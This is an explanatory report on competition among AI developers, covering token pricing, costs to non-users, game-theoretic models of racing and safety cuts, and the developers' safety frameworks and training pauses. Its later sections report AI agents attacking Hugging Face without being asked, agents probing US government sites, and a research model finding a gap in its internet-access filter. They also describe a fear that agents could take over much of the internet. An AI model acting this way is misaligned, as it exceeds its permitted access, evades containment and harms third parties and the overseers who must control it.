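The computing costs include more than serving customers, so Anthropic spent less than 58 cents per dollar of revenue on computing to serve them in the third quarter. Unless its other costs of serving customers were very large, its average price was well above what it cost to serve them.

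Anthropic's return to a loss is weak evidence that the price war pushed prices too low, because other costs were much larger than the effect of the price cuts. Anthropic estimates that the cuts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, slightly more than the loss, but customers would have bought less at the old prices. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company spent $5 billion on short-term computing capacity, which cost more than its long-term contracts. Anthropic also recorded about $2 billion in charges for matching donations, and would have made an operating profit without them.

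OpenAI's finances looked much worse in 2025, with revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, which relies on accounts that the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified. With the same sales and costs, OpenAI would have needed prices 2.6 times as high to break even. But much of its spending was on research and growth, so the loss doesn't show that it served customers below cost. A developer can also close such a gap without raising prices if its revenue grows faster than its spending on computing, as Anthropic's record shows.

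Averages can hide losses on some customers, most likely subscribers. At Claude Opus 5.5's list prices, the fifty-step task costs about $1.29, so someone who runs one a day on a $20 monthly plan gets about $39 worth of use a month. If serving costs half the list price, the developer roughly breaks even on this person but loses $38 a month on someone who runs three a day. People who seldom use their subscriptions make up the difference. When Anthropic announced its weekly limits in 2025, it said one customer on a $200 plan had used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of its models.

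Subscriptions brought in only 21 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so such losses need not threaten the company. But they make flat-rate plans the most likely place for a price increase, which might come as tighter usage limits with the monthly fee unchanged.

### Whether prices could rise later

Some developers may run out of money, and the survivors could then charge more. American courts treat low prices as predatory only if the seller charges less than its costs and has a realistic prospect of recovering the losses later. The second condition matters to customers too, because if the survivors can't raise prices afterwards, customers keep what they saved.

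Anthropic has a reason to want more revenue, because it has committed to spend about $895 billion on computing. Sacra expects about $447.5 billion of that to be spent before 2031, an average of about $105 billion a year, and puts Anthropic's annualized revenue at $80 billion at the end of October. Williams (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* that annual revenue must reach hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup the spending. But customers can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) stresses in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.

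These commitments could also push prices down. A developer that must pay for its chips whether or not it uses them saves little by leaving them idle. If demand is weaker than expected, it does better to sell tokens at any price above the small extra cost of producing them, much as an airline sells its last empty seats cheaply. Prices are more likely to rise if demand stays strong while several developers leave. Anthropic is not under immediate pressure, since it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*).

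Open-weight models limit how much closed developers can later raise prices. Suppose a host charges $1 to do a task with an open model, the customer would pay $0.50 more for a closed model's better result, and switching would cost the equivalent of $0.30 per task. The closed developer can then charge at most $1.80. Driving the open model's developer out of business wouldn't remove this limit, because anyone who has the weights can keep running them.

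Some evidence suggests that the ceiling already matters. Woolf observes from an OpenAI chart of quality against cost per task that, without July's 80 per cent price cut, GPT-5.6 Luna would have lost to DeepSeek's open V4 Pro. This makes pressure from Chinese models a more plausible explanation for the cut than the timing of Kimi K3 alone would. But OpenAI was already considering cuts in June, before K3, because it expected Anthropic to make some, according to a Wall Street Journal report described in *OpenAI could cut ChatGPT prices to win you over from Claude* (Bonggolto, 2026).

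How much competition limits prices depends on how readily customers switch. Woolf thinks that, at least in programming, they can switch by changing a setting. Demirer and colleagues found that more than half of firms used only one model in a given month, and that most of the others sent over 90 per cent of their work to a single model. Firms that rarely try alternatives will accept a larger price increase before they leave.

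The ceiling also applies only to what open models can do. If nobody released another open model, and closed models improved until their advantage was worth $5 per task, the maximum price in the example would rise from $1.80 to $6.30. The abilities people use today would probably stay cheap, but the best models could become expensive. Their price therefore depends largely on whether someone keeps paying to train new open models, which earn their developers little when others host them.

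### Costs for people who buy no AI

AI can raise a household's expenses even if nobody in it uses AI. Data centres need the same kinds of memory chips as phones and computers, and factories can't expand quickly. The market research firm IDC estimates that AI orders and long-term supply agreements now take about half of the available memory capacity. It expects the average smartphone price to rise by about 29 per cent, according to Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026). A rise of that size would add $116 to the price of a $400 phone, almost as much as six months of a $20-a-month subscription.

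The price of a particular phone may rise less than the average price, because part of the rise in the average comes from manufacturers selling fewer cheap phones. IDC expects them to ship about 180 million phones priced under $200 in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025. This decline hurts people who can't afford a more expensive phone, many of whom also have no AI subscription.

The effect on electricity bills varies more from place to place. A large new customer can lower everyone's rates by sharing the fixed cost of the grid. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found in 2025 that American states where demand had grown fastest since 2019 tended to have smaller price increases. But if demand outgrows the supply of power plants, all customers pay more for the scarce capacity.

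The grid operator PJM, which serves about 67 million people in the eastern United States, pays power plants in advance to be available. The price it paid rose from $29 to $270 per megawatt per day for the year starting in June 2025. Monitoring Analytics, the market's independent monitor, attributed about $9.3 billion of the $14.7 billion total cost to data centres, including ones that were still only forecast. That $9.3 billion comes to nearly $140 per person in the region, though businesses pay much of it directly.

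Competition probably adds to these costs, but nobody knows by how much. Rivals that each train their own model need more chips and power than one developer would, and each may reserve extra capacity in case it runs short. Lower token prices also lead people to use AI more. But a single developer whose products were in high demand would also want a lot of memory and electricity.

### Whether cheaper AI has lowered other prices

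Cheaper tokens alone can't lower the general price level much, because businesses still spend so little on them. Nagle and Yue estimate that users worldwide could save $24.8 billion a year by switching to open models, an amount equal to about 0.1 per cent of American consumer spending. AI could lower prices much more by reducing the labour needed to produce goods and services.

A company can save a lot on one activity and still lower its prices only slightly. If customer service makes up 10 per cent of a company's costs and AI makes it 30 per cent cheaper, total costs fall by 3 per cent. Strong competition may push the company's prices down by nearly as much, but a company with few competitors may keep half the saving or more. Airbnb's use of a free Chinese model, for example, makes holidays cheaper only if Airbnb lowers its fees or hosts lower their rates.

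Companies' own reports suggest that the savings are still modest. The consulting firm Bain surveyed nearly 1,000 companies that had invested in AI, and 40 per cent reported cost savings below 10 per cent, according to Axios. Some individual results are much better. According to Sacra, the accounting firm PwC reported cutting an insurance underwriting process from ten weeks to ten days, but this saved time and may not have lowered what insurance customers paid.

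Larger savings may come slowly, because the OECD expects broad productivity gains to depend on reorganisation and on investment in data and skills. So far, there is little direct evidence that AI has lowered the prices of other things people buy. Price increases for memory and electricity capacity are easier to trace because AI developers buy these directly, while any savings must reach people through thousands of companies that use AI in different ways.

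## Why competition may lead developers to cut safety work

A developer that wants to release a model before its rivals do can save time by testing it less. It can also move chips and researchers from safety work to making models more capable. Safety work includes checking whether a model could help someone build a weapon, training it to do what its developers and users intend, and delaying a release when a test goes badly. In a race to the bottom on safety, every developer cuts this work because the others do, and they may all take risks that none of them wanted without any of them getting ahead.

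In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Competitive dynamics tied with dangerous capabilities for the highest average severity. On average, the experts saw a 16.6 per cent chance that competition would lead to catastrophic harm within five years if companies and governments carried on as usual. The definition of catastrophic was broad, and either a million deaths or $100 billion in losses would qualify. These figures are only opinions, so the reasoning behind them also matters.

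### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability, c, is a random number between 0 and μ. Each team chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

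Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures how much the teams dislike losing to each other. The value of e ranges from 0, where a team does not care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one team lowers its safety level by a tiny amount, ε:

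- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to the team and losing is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is s × e. The team therefore gains ε × s × e/μ.
- It might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of ε. This costs it ε/n.

The teams have no reason to change their safety level when the gain equals the cost:

s × e/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(n × e)

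In a model by Armstrong and colleagues, n teams race to build AI, and each chooses a safety level s, which is its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. They find that s = μ/(ne), capped at 1, where μ is the importance of capability relative to safety in winning the race and e is the enmity between teams. If μ = 1 and e = 0.5, then s = 2/n, so two teams take no risk, three accept a 33 per cent chance of disaster, and four accept 50 per cent. A team's own precautions matter only if it wins, which is less likely when it has more rivals, but the extra chance of winning that it gets by cutting safety stays the same.

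The risk teams take depends on how much they dislike losing and how much their capabilities vary, as well as on the number of teams. Four teams would also take no risk if they disliked losing half as much (e = 0.25) or if their capabilities varied twice as much (μ = 2). In the second case, differences in skill would usually decide the race, so cutting safety would seldom change the winner.

### What changes when teams know more

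Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when each team knows its own capability, and when every team knows everyone's. With μ = 1 and e = 0.5, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Four teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 68% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 61% |

A team that knows it is weak has little to lose by taking risks, because it probably won't win. With two teams, a team of capability 0.3 chooses a safety level of only 0.2. Strong teams also become less careful, because the weak teams' risk-taking brings all the scores closer together, so a small cut in safety is more likely to change who wins.

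When every team knows everyone's capability, the most capable team always wins, and its safety level depends on its lead over the second. If the lead is 0.2, it can choose a safety level of 0.4 and still win. To overtake it, the second team would have to go below 0.2, which would give its AI less than a 20 per cent chance of success. If the second team doesn't try, it has a 40 per cent chance of an outcome worth half as much to it as its own success, which is at least as good. With a lead of 0.1, the most capable team could choose a safety level of only 0.2. A close rival is therefore more dangerous than a distant one, which is worrying in a market where the leaders overtake each other within weeks.

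More teams can occasionally make the race safer. If capabilities vary a lot (μ = 5) and each team knows only its own, going from two teams to four cuts the chance of disaster from 3 per cent to about 1 per cent. The chance falls because only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team rarely wins against several others.

These results depend on strong assumptions. In the model, safety work always slows a team down, only one team wins, and each team chooses its safety level once and can't react to the others. Buyers also have no preference for safer AI. These assumptions don't match today's developers, who release models repeatedly, watch each other and sell competing products at the same time. The model fits better if developers expect whoever builds AGI first to gain a permanent lead.

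In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide their resources between speed and safety, with the industry's total resources fixed. If more firms share that total, the industry puts more of it into speed, and AGI is more likely to end in disaster. When the market is large enough, firms in the model race even though reaching AGI would on average leave them worse off. The assumption of a fixed total matters, though, because new AI developers have brought in new money and chips, and some of that could go to safety work.

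### When a disaster would hit everyone

It seems natural to expect that a big enough danger would make everyone more careful. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it may not. Two rivals are each deciding whether to deploy AGI. Deploying costs I and wins a prize of V if the AGI is safe, which has probability π. If it isn't safe, both rivals suffer a loss of D. Suppose the winner takes the whole prize. A rival then compares these two outcomes:

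Deploying first: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Letting the other deploy first: −(1 − π)D

The expected loss from a disaster, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it doesn't affect the comparison. Each rival prefers to go first whenever πV is greater than I, however bad the disaster would be.

For example, let V = 20, I = 10, π = 0.8 and D = 100. Going first is worth 16 − 20 − 10 = −14, and going second is worth −20. Both rivals would be better off if neither deployed, since each would then get 0, but each would rather go first than second. If the disaster were ten times as bad (D = 1,000), the figures would be −194 and −200, and going first would still be better by 6.

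The danger can even give a developer more reason to race. If a developer thinks its own AGI would be safe with probability 0.8 but its rival's with only 0.7, letting the rival go first is worth −30, and the advantage of going first rises from 6 to 16. The worse the disaster, the larger this advantage. Developers that worry a lot about disaster and trust themselves more than their rivals therefore have an especially strong reason to race.

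The disaster term cancels out only because Tan assumes that if one rival waits, the other deploys anyway, with the same chance of disaster. If the other would wait too, the choice would be between −14 and 0, and the size of the disaster would matter a lot. Tan acknowledges that a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon allows stable cooperation when the danger outweighs the advantage of going first. He replies that their model describes the choice before a race starts, while his describes a race already under way.

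*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two rival firms that react to each other and can speed up, slow down or pause at any time, while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, and it would permanently end both firms' profits. Both firms are therefore safer when the leader pauses. The firms race if the risk is low. If it is high, racing is no longer stable, and the leader waits for safety research to catch up. At intermediate risk, either pattern can last, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

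Suppose both firms' profits would grow by 20 per cent a year if they raced and by 10 per cent if they kept pace with safety research. If the risk from racing were constant, racing would be worth more to them only if the chance of disaster was below about 10 per cent a year. Each firm might still race at a somewhat higher risk if it expected the other to race.

Even a large danger will restrain a company only if the company's own caution can make a disaster less likely. That is hard to do alone when rivals are close behind. A leading developer that pauses for three months does little to reduce the risk if another developer reaches the same capability in three weeks and keeps going.

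Fudenberg and Koh also find that secrecy makes restraint harder. A firm that can hide its progress for a while can build a bigger lead before its rival responds, so it gains more by abandoning restraint. Armstrong and colleagues found that information makes a race more dangerous, but the teams in their model choose only once. Those teams can use information to decide when to gamble, but they can't respond to a rival's restraint. Fudenberg and Koh's result applies better to real developers, who make these choices repeatedly.

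Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three developers racing from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The race takes 18 months and carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If the developers all followed the pace that was best for them jointly, the same progress would take 69 months, with a 4.1 per cent chance of catastrophe. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from another group's scenario, so these figures are not forecasts.

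The comparisons between policies are more useful than the individual figures, although both depend on the same inputs. Requiring every developer to use 25 per cent of its computing power for safety, instead of 5 per cent, would reduce the chance of catastrophe only to 53.6 per cent if they kept racing. If one developer slowed down alone, that would achieve much less than a rule for all three developers.

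In Gan's model, the developers would slow down voluntarily if each one published its discoveries immediately, because nobody could get ahead. Imitation that weakens the reward for leading may therefore reduce both research and the temptation to cut safety. Gan notes that real open releases are much less effective because they come late and leave out part of the research. Developers outside the group could also use whatever it published.

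### How people behave in a simulated race

These models assume that people respond to rivals in a calculating way. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people actually respond, using data from 338 participants recruited online. The participants played in pairs, and each ran an imaginary technology company.

In every round, each player chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a company forward by 1 step, while Unsafe moved it forward by 1.5 steps and earned more points. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The company ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied companies split the prize.

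A winner could suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned. Its chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which it had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. The table shows what a player would earn on average, in points, if both players made the same choice in every round.

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Only you Unsafe | Only rival Unsafe | Both Unsafe |
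|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 |

At 10 per cent, a player does better by choosing Unsafe, whatever the rival does. At 60 and 90 per cent, a player does best by matching the rival, and both do much better if both are safe.

Participants chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, and 56 per cent of the time when it was 60 or 90 per cent. Fernández Domingos and Han had registered two predictions before the experiment, and the results supported neither. They expected people to be more careful at 90 per cent than at 60, and they expected people who took more risk in a separate gambling task to choose Unsafe at a different rate from the rest. The researchers added the 10 per cent group after seeing early results.

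The odds that a participant would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had chosen Unsafe in the previous round. This is consistent with the fear that cutting corners spreads from one competitor to another, but also with simple self-interest, since matching the rival was often the best strategy.

The evidence that falling behind made people take risks is weaker, despite the paper's title. When both players had just chosen Safe, participants who were behind chose Unsafe more often, but this result was statistically significant in only one of two versions of the analysis. Participants who had just chosen Unsafe were, if anything, less likely to choose it again when they were behind. In the type of analysis the researchers had planned, the effects of the rival's choice and of the player's position both narrowly missed statistical significance.

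The experiment also can't show that competition makes people less careful, because every participant had a rival. Testing this would require a comparison group that played alone or had less to gain by winning.

The participants played for about 20 minutes and could earn a bonus of at most £5, while an AI company's managers answer to investors, customers and courts over many years. A setback in the game hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas the worst AI disasters would hurt many others. Because of these differences, researchers can't use the game to calculate how much safety work a company would cut. It can still show how people behave under certain incentives, and if participants had ignored their rivals completely, that would have counted against the theory.

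*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes the same game with language models as the players. The models' strategies were more extreme and less varied than people's, which could matter if companies come to rely on AI for such decisions.

### The case for racing and the case against it

Some people accept that racing is dangerous and still think their side should do it. The usual form of the argument is about countries, most often the United States and China, although the heads of AI companies make it too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, who reject it, set it out in four steps:

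1. It is possible to build AGI soon.
2. Whoever controls AGI while others do not will be able to dominate them, economically and then militarily.
3. A country's safety therefore depends on who gets there first.
4. Rivals are racing already, or soon will be.

Supporters add that AGI could cure diseases and make everyone richer, so many people would benefit if it arrived sooner. They also argue that slowing down would do little for safety, because researchers learn how to control powerful AI by studying it and using it as an assistant. In Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps suggests that faster development could make relations between rival states more stable by ending a period of uncertainty.

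Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum express the disagreement as payoffs. The first column below shows the payoffs as those who favour racing see them. The second reflects the dangers of a race, and the third also reflects doubts about whether the winner could dominate.

| | For racing | Counting the dangers | Doubting domination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Only you race | 4 | 4 | 3 |
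| Only your rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The first column is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by racing, whatever its rival does, but both would prefer that neither raced.

They give three reasons to assign a lower value to a race in which both sides take part. First, AI could cause a catastrophe in several ways, including a war to stop a rival from getting AGI and misuse by whoever controls it. Solving the technical problem of control would not remove these dangers. Second, laws and institutions adapt slowly, and faster AI research does not speed them up much. Third, much safety research tests whether a model is dangerous, which is of little use if competitive pressure keeps the developer from stopping when it is. If development goes twice as fast, researchers also have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it.

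Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put a lower value on being the only one to race, because domination would probably take a large lead, and rivals can erase a small one through copying, theft or sabotage. The short leads in today's market support their argument. But a short lead could become more valuable if AI greatly speeds up AI research. If the length of tasks that AI models can handle doubles every 3.6 months, a model with a three-month lead can handle tasks about 1.8 times as long as a rival's can. If that length doubled every two weeks, the same lead would mean tasks about 90 times as long. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that such rapid progress would also make it more likely that nobody stayed in control.

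They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. This is only just true on their numbers, because in the last column racing is as good as holding back if the rival holds back (3 against 3), and better if the rival races (1 against 0). So a country that could not influence its rival would still do at least as well by racing.

Their case therefore depends on whether restraint by one side makes the other less likely to race. With the payoffs in the last column, holding back is better than racing if it cuts the rival's chance of racing by more than a third, for example from 90 per cent to below 60. The exact fraction means little, since they intended the numbers only to rank the outcomes. They also argue that cooperation has benefits of its own. If so, mutual restraint is worth more than 3, and holding back becomes the best reply to a rival that holds back.

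Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the condition is realistic. When they wrote, governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced AI, and they saw no evidence of an all-out race. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, still judge that China does not appear determined to race to superintelligence. If that is right, an American effort to beat China could prompt China to start racing. Agreements not to race would need a way to check that each side was complying, and penalties for breaking them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race.

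A company has less influence over its rivals than a large country has over its own. Each of the three leading American developers would have to persuade the other two not to race, as well as the developers a few months behind them. Competition law may also restrict what they can agree to. The argument against racing is therefore harder for one company to act on, and better suited to a rule that covers every developer.

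### How competition can make AI safer

Some safety work also makes a better product, although the simplest models of an AI race assume it only slows a developer down. Businesses don't want an agent that deletes their files or invents figures, and training a model to follow instructions reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell. In 2019 Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, who were worried about competitive pressure, listed market forces and liability law among the existing incentives to develop AI responsibly.

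Customers can more easily punish an unreliable developer if it has competitors they can switch to. Suppose a developer earns $10 billion a year, and $100 million of extra testing would cut the chance of a serious failure from 10 per cent to 5 per cent. If a failure would drive away 30 per cent of its business for a year, the testing would save $150 million on average, more than it costs. A monopolist might lose only 5 per cent of its business, so the same testing would save it only $25 million on average, and it would have no financial reason to pay for the testing. The financial pressure to test is weaker where customers rarely try other models, as is true of many firms.

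Customers also care mostly about harm to themselves. A company that uses a model to write software loses nothing when a stranger uses the same model to plan an attack. It may even prefer a developer with fewer safeguards if the safeguards sometimes block legitimate work. Competition for customers will therefore probably do more to prevent everyday failures than to prevent rare disasters that hurt other people.

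Liability can fill part of this gap by making a developer pay for harm to others. In Tan's model, the loss from a disaster does not affect either rival's decision about when to deploy, because both suffer equally. A penalty that falls only on the rival that deploys an unsafe system does affect that decision, because it gives each a reason to wait. To make the rivals as careful as society would want, the penalty would have to be twice the loss that each suffers in a disaster. No company could pay that for a global catastrophe. A company with $100 billion in assets can pay at most a tenth of a $1 trillion loss, so it has little financial reason to worry about the rest. Tan therefore proposes that developers deposit money before deployment and lose it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything goes wrong.

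Rivals also have a reason to find each other's faults. Google's Project Zero, a team of security researchers, has looked for flaws in other companies' software since 2014, and it normally publishes them after 90 days even if the company has not fixed them. AI developers can test each other's public models in the same way and have the skills to do it well. A monopolist would have no rivals to test its models, although universities and government institutes still could. Rivals can't test models that a developer uses only internally, and they may keep quiet about a weakness that their own models share.

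A developer that cuts safety work may also lose time. Suppose skipping tests saves it three months but adds 15 percentage points to the chance of an accident that leads the government to stop its work for two years. The added expected delay is 3.6 months, more than the time saved. If rivals could keep working during the stoppage, the developer would also fall behind them. Skipping tests may still seem worthwhile to a developer that expects to win before anything goes wrong, or that doubts a government would stop it.

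Finally, competition can make second place worth having. The rivals Tan describes race because the loser gets nothing. In the earlier example, if the second to deploy could still earn 40 per cent of the prize, going first would be worth 9.6 − 20 − 10 = −20.4 and going second 6.4 − 20 = −13.6, so neither would want to go first. Tan suggests creating such a share by treaty, but a market in which followers catch up and keep many customers has some of the same effect. This applies only to developers that expect the market to stay that way. A developer that believes AGI will permanently end the competition will expect no share for second place, however well followers are doing today.

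## What developers and governments have done under competitive pressure

The leading developers publish safety frameworks, in which they promise to test their models for dangerous abilities and to add safeguards when they find any. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each written that their precautions may depend on what rivals do.

### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not release a model with a "High" level of a dangerous ability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the "Critical" level, the company also needs safeguards during development. An internal advisory group recommends the safeguards, but OpenAI's leaders can reject its advice.

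In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause that allows it to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI promises to first confirm that the risk has really changed, announce any change to its safeguards, check that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than the other developer.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar clause in a footnote by October 2024. The policy also committed Anthropic to pause training if it could not make a model safe enough. In February 2026 the company replaced that commitment with a promise to delay only if its leaders believed both that Anthropic was ahead of its rivals and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Kaplan told Time magazine that one-sided commitments made little sense while competitors were moving ahead. Google DeepMind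 wrote in February 2025 that its use of its own safety protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

The reasoning behind these clauses applies better to some dangers than to others. If criminals can already get help with a cyberattack from one model, a second equally helpful model adds little danger. But each company's model could also escape its developer's control, and a rival's carelessness does not make that less likely, so it gives the company no good reason to be less careful. If four developers each have an independent 5 per cent chance of such an escape, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95^4, or about 19 per cent.

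OpenAI began rewriting its framework in August 2026. Most of the document dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still hypothetical, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI has a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for California and EU law. California requires large developers to follow the framework they publish and to explain any material change within 30 days. The law does not prohibit them from weakening the framework, so a developer can still relax its safeguards in response to a rival if it does so openly.

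### Shorter tests and late documents

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week to examine its o3 model, compared with six months for GPT-4. People familiar with the tests blamed pressure to keep up with rivals. OpenAI said automated tests had made the process more efficient.

Some developers have published safety documents after releasing the models they cover. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called experimental, in March 2025. It published the model card, a document describing the model's tests and risks, about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 that July without a model card and published one in August.

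These tests were clearly shorter and these documents late, but it is much less clear that competition was the cause. GPT-4 was a large and unfamiliar step, while o3 was a smaller one among many models that OpenAI released in quick succession, and a smaller step may need less testing. A model card can also be late because a company is badly organised. The people who blamed competition for the short o3 tests had inside knowledge, but they were anonymous and outsiders could not check what they said.

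The changes to the frameworks are stronger evidence, because OpenAI's clause makes rivals a reason to relax its framework, and an Anthropic executive gave competition as a reason for dropping a commitment. But a company that also wants the revenue may prefer to blame its competitors.

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. But OpenAI says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

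### OpenAI's two pauses

Developers have also slowed down while rivals were close. On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer, according to SmarterX, a company that follows the industry.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two causes. The first was that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, without being asked to. The second was early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity.

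OpenAI also introduced new rules for stopping work. Its monitoring tools should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they must pause the training run or test, according to Fortune (2026). Monitoring a model adds about 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run it. If all of a developer's experiments needed that much extra computing power, the developer could run one sixth fewer of them on the same chips. By Tadepalli's formula, its algorithms would then improve about 8 per cent more slowly.

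Two weeks after the announcement, OpenAI concluded that Astra did reach the Critical level. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model could, with the right tools, find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released the model that same week with stronger safeguards.

The second pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October and covered training of OpenAI's most capable models. An internal research model had found a gap in the filter meant to restrict its internet access, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI announced the pause hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites over the summer, so early news reports, including Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*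 (2026), connected the two.

During this pause, OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour. On the same day, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

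Together the pauses lasted about 25 days. At METR's estimated pace, the length of task that models can handle grows by about 17 per cent in that time, so a complete stop could have lost OpenAI roughly that much progress at most. It lost less than that because it stopped only some of its training and its researchers could do other work.

OpenAI paused even though Anthropic and Google were close, so it cared about more than speed. But it stopped after things had gone wrong, and that is easier to justify to investors and staff than stopping as a precaution. OpenAI was also short of computing power. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan in September. Chips not used for training can serve customers, so pausing may have hurt OpenAI less than it would have at another time,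 though there is no evidence that the shortage motivated the pause.

Anthropic did not pause in August, saying that its safeguards already prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause. But on 30 November it said it would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, according to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. Anthropic said it was not responding to a particular security incident, which makes this a clearer case of precaution than OpenAI's pauses.

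### Amodei's proposal to slow down together

On 12 September, between OpenAI's two pauses, Anthropic's chief executive called for the whole industry to improve its models more slowly. His first reason, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mostly because AI was helping to build its successors. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as badly behaved as those in the Hugging Face incident could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

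He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

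Amodei wrote that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling powerful ones. But he now believed that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He thought that if developers slowed down together, none would have to give up its commercial position.

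Altman had already discussed a joint pause with his staff. He supported the essay, saying that a shift towards safety would be worth the cost, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026). Musk replied within hours that "Dario is right", according to *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper.

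Amodei thinks competition can also improve safety, in what he calls a race to the top. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. After a few such messages, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible, since AI companies compete hard for a small number of researchers. But he is describing his own company's strategy, and he concedes that it works best for the leader, though being ahead also speeds up the field.

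### Slower progress and a price war at the same time

Ten days after the essay, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, within hours of each other. This looked like hypocrisy to many people, though Nolan (2026) points out in *What AI slowdown?* that none of the three models was a major step up in ability. Anthropic said that Opus 5.5 performed about as well as its existing flagship and cost about 40 per cent less to run than Opus 5. The company also gave Opus 5.5 the safeguards it had previously reserved for that flagship.

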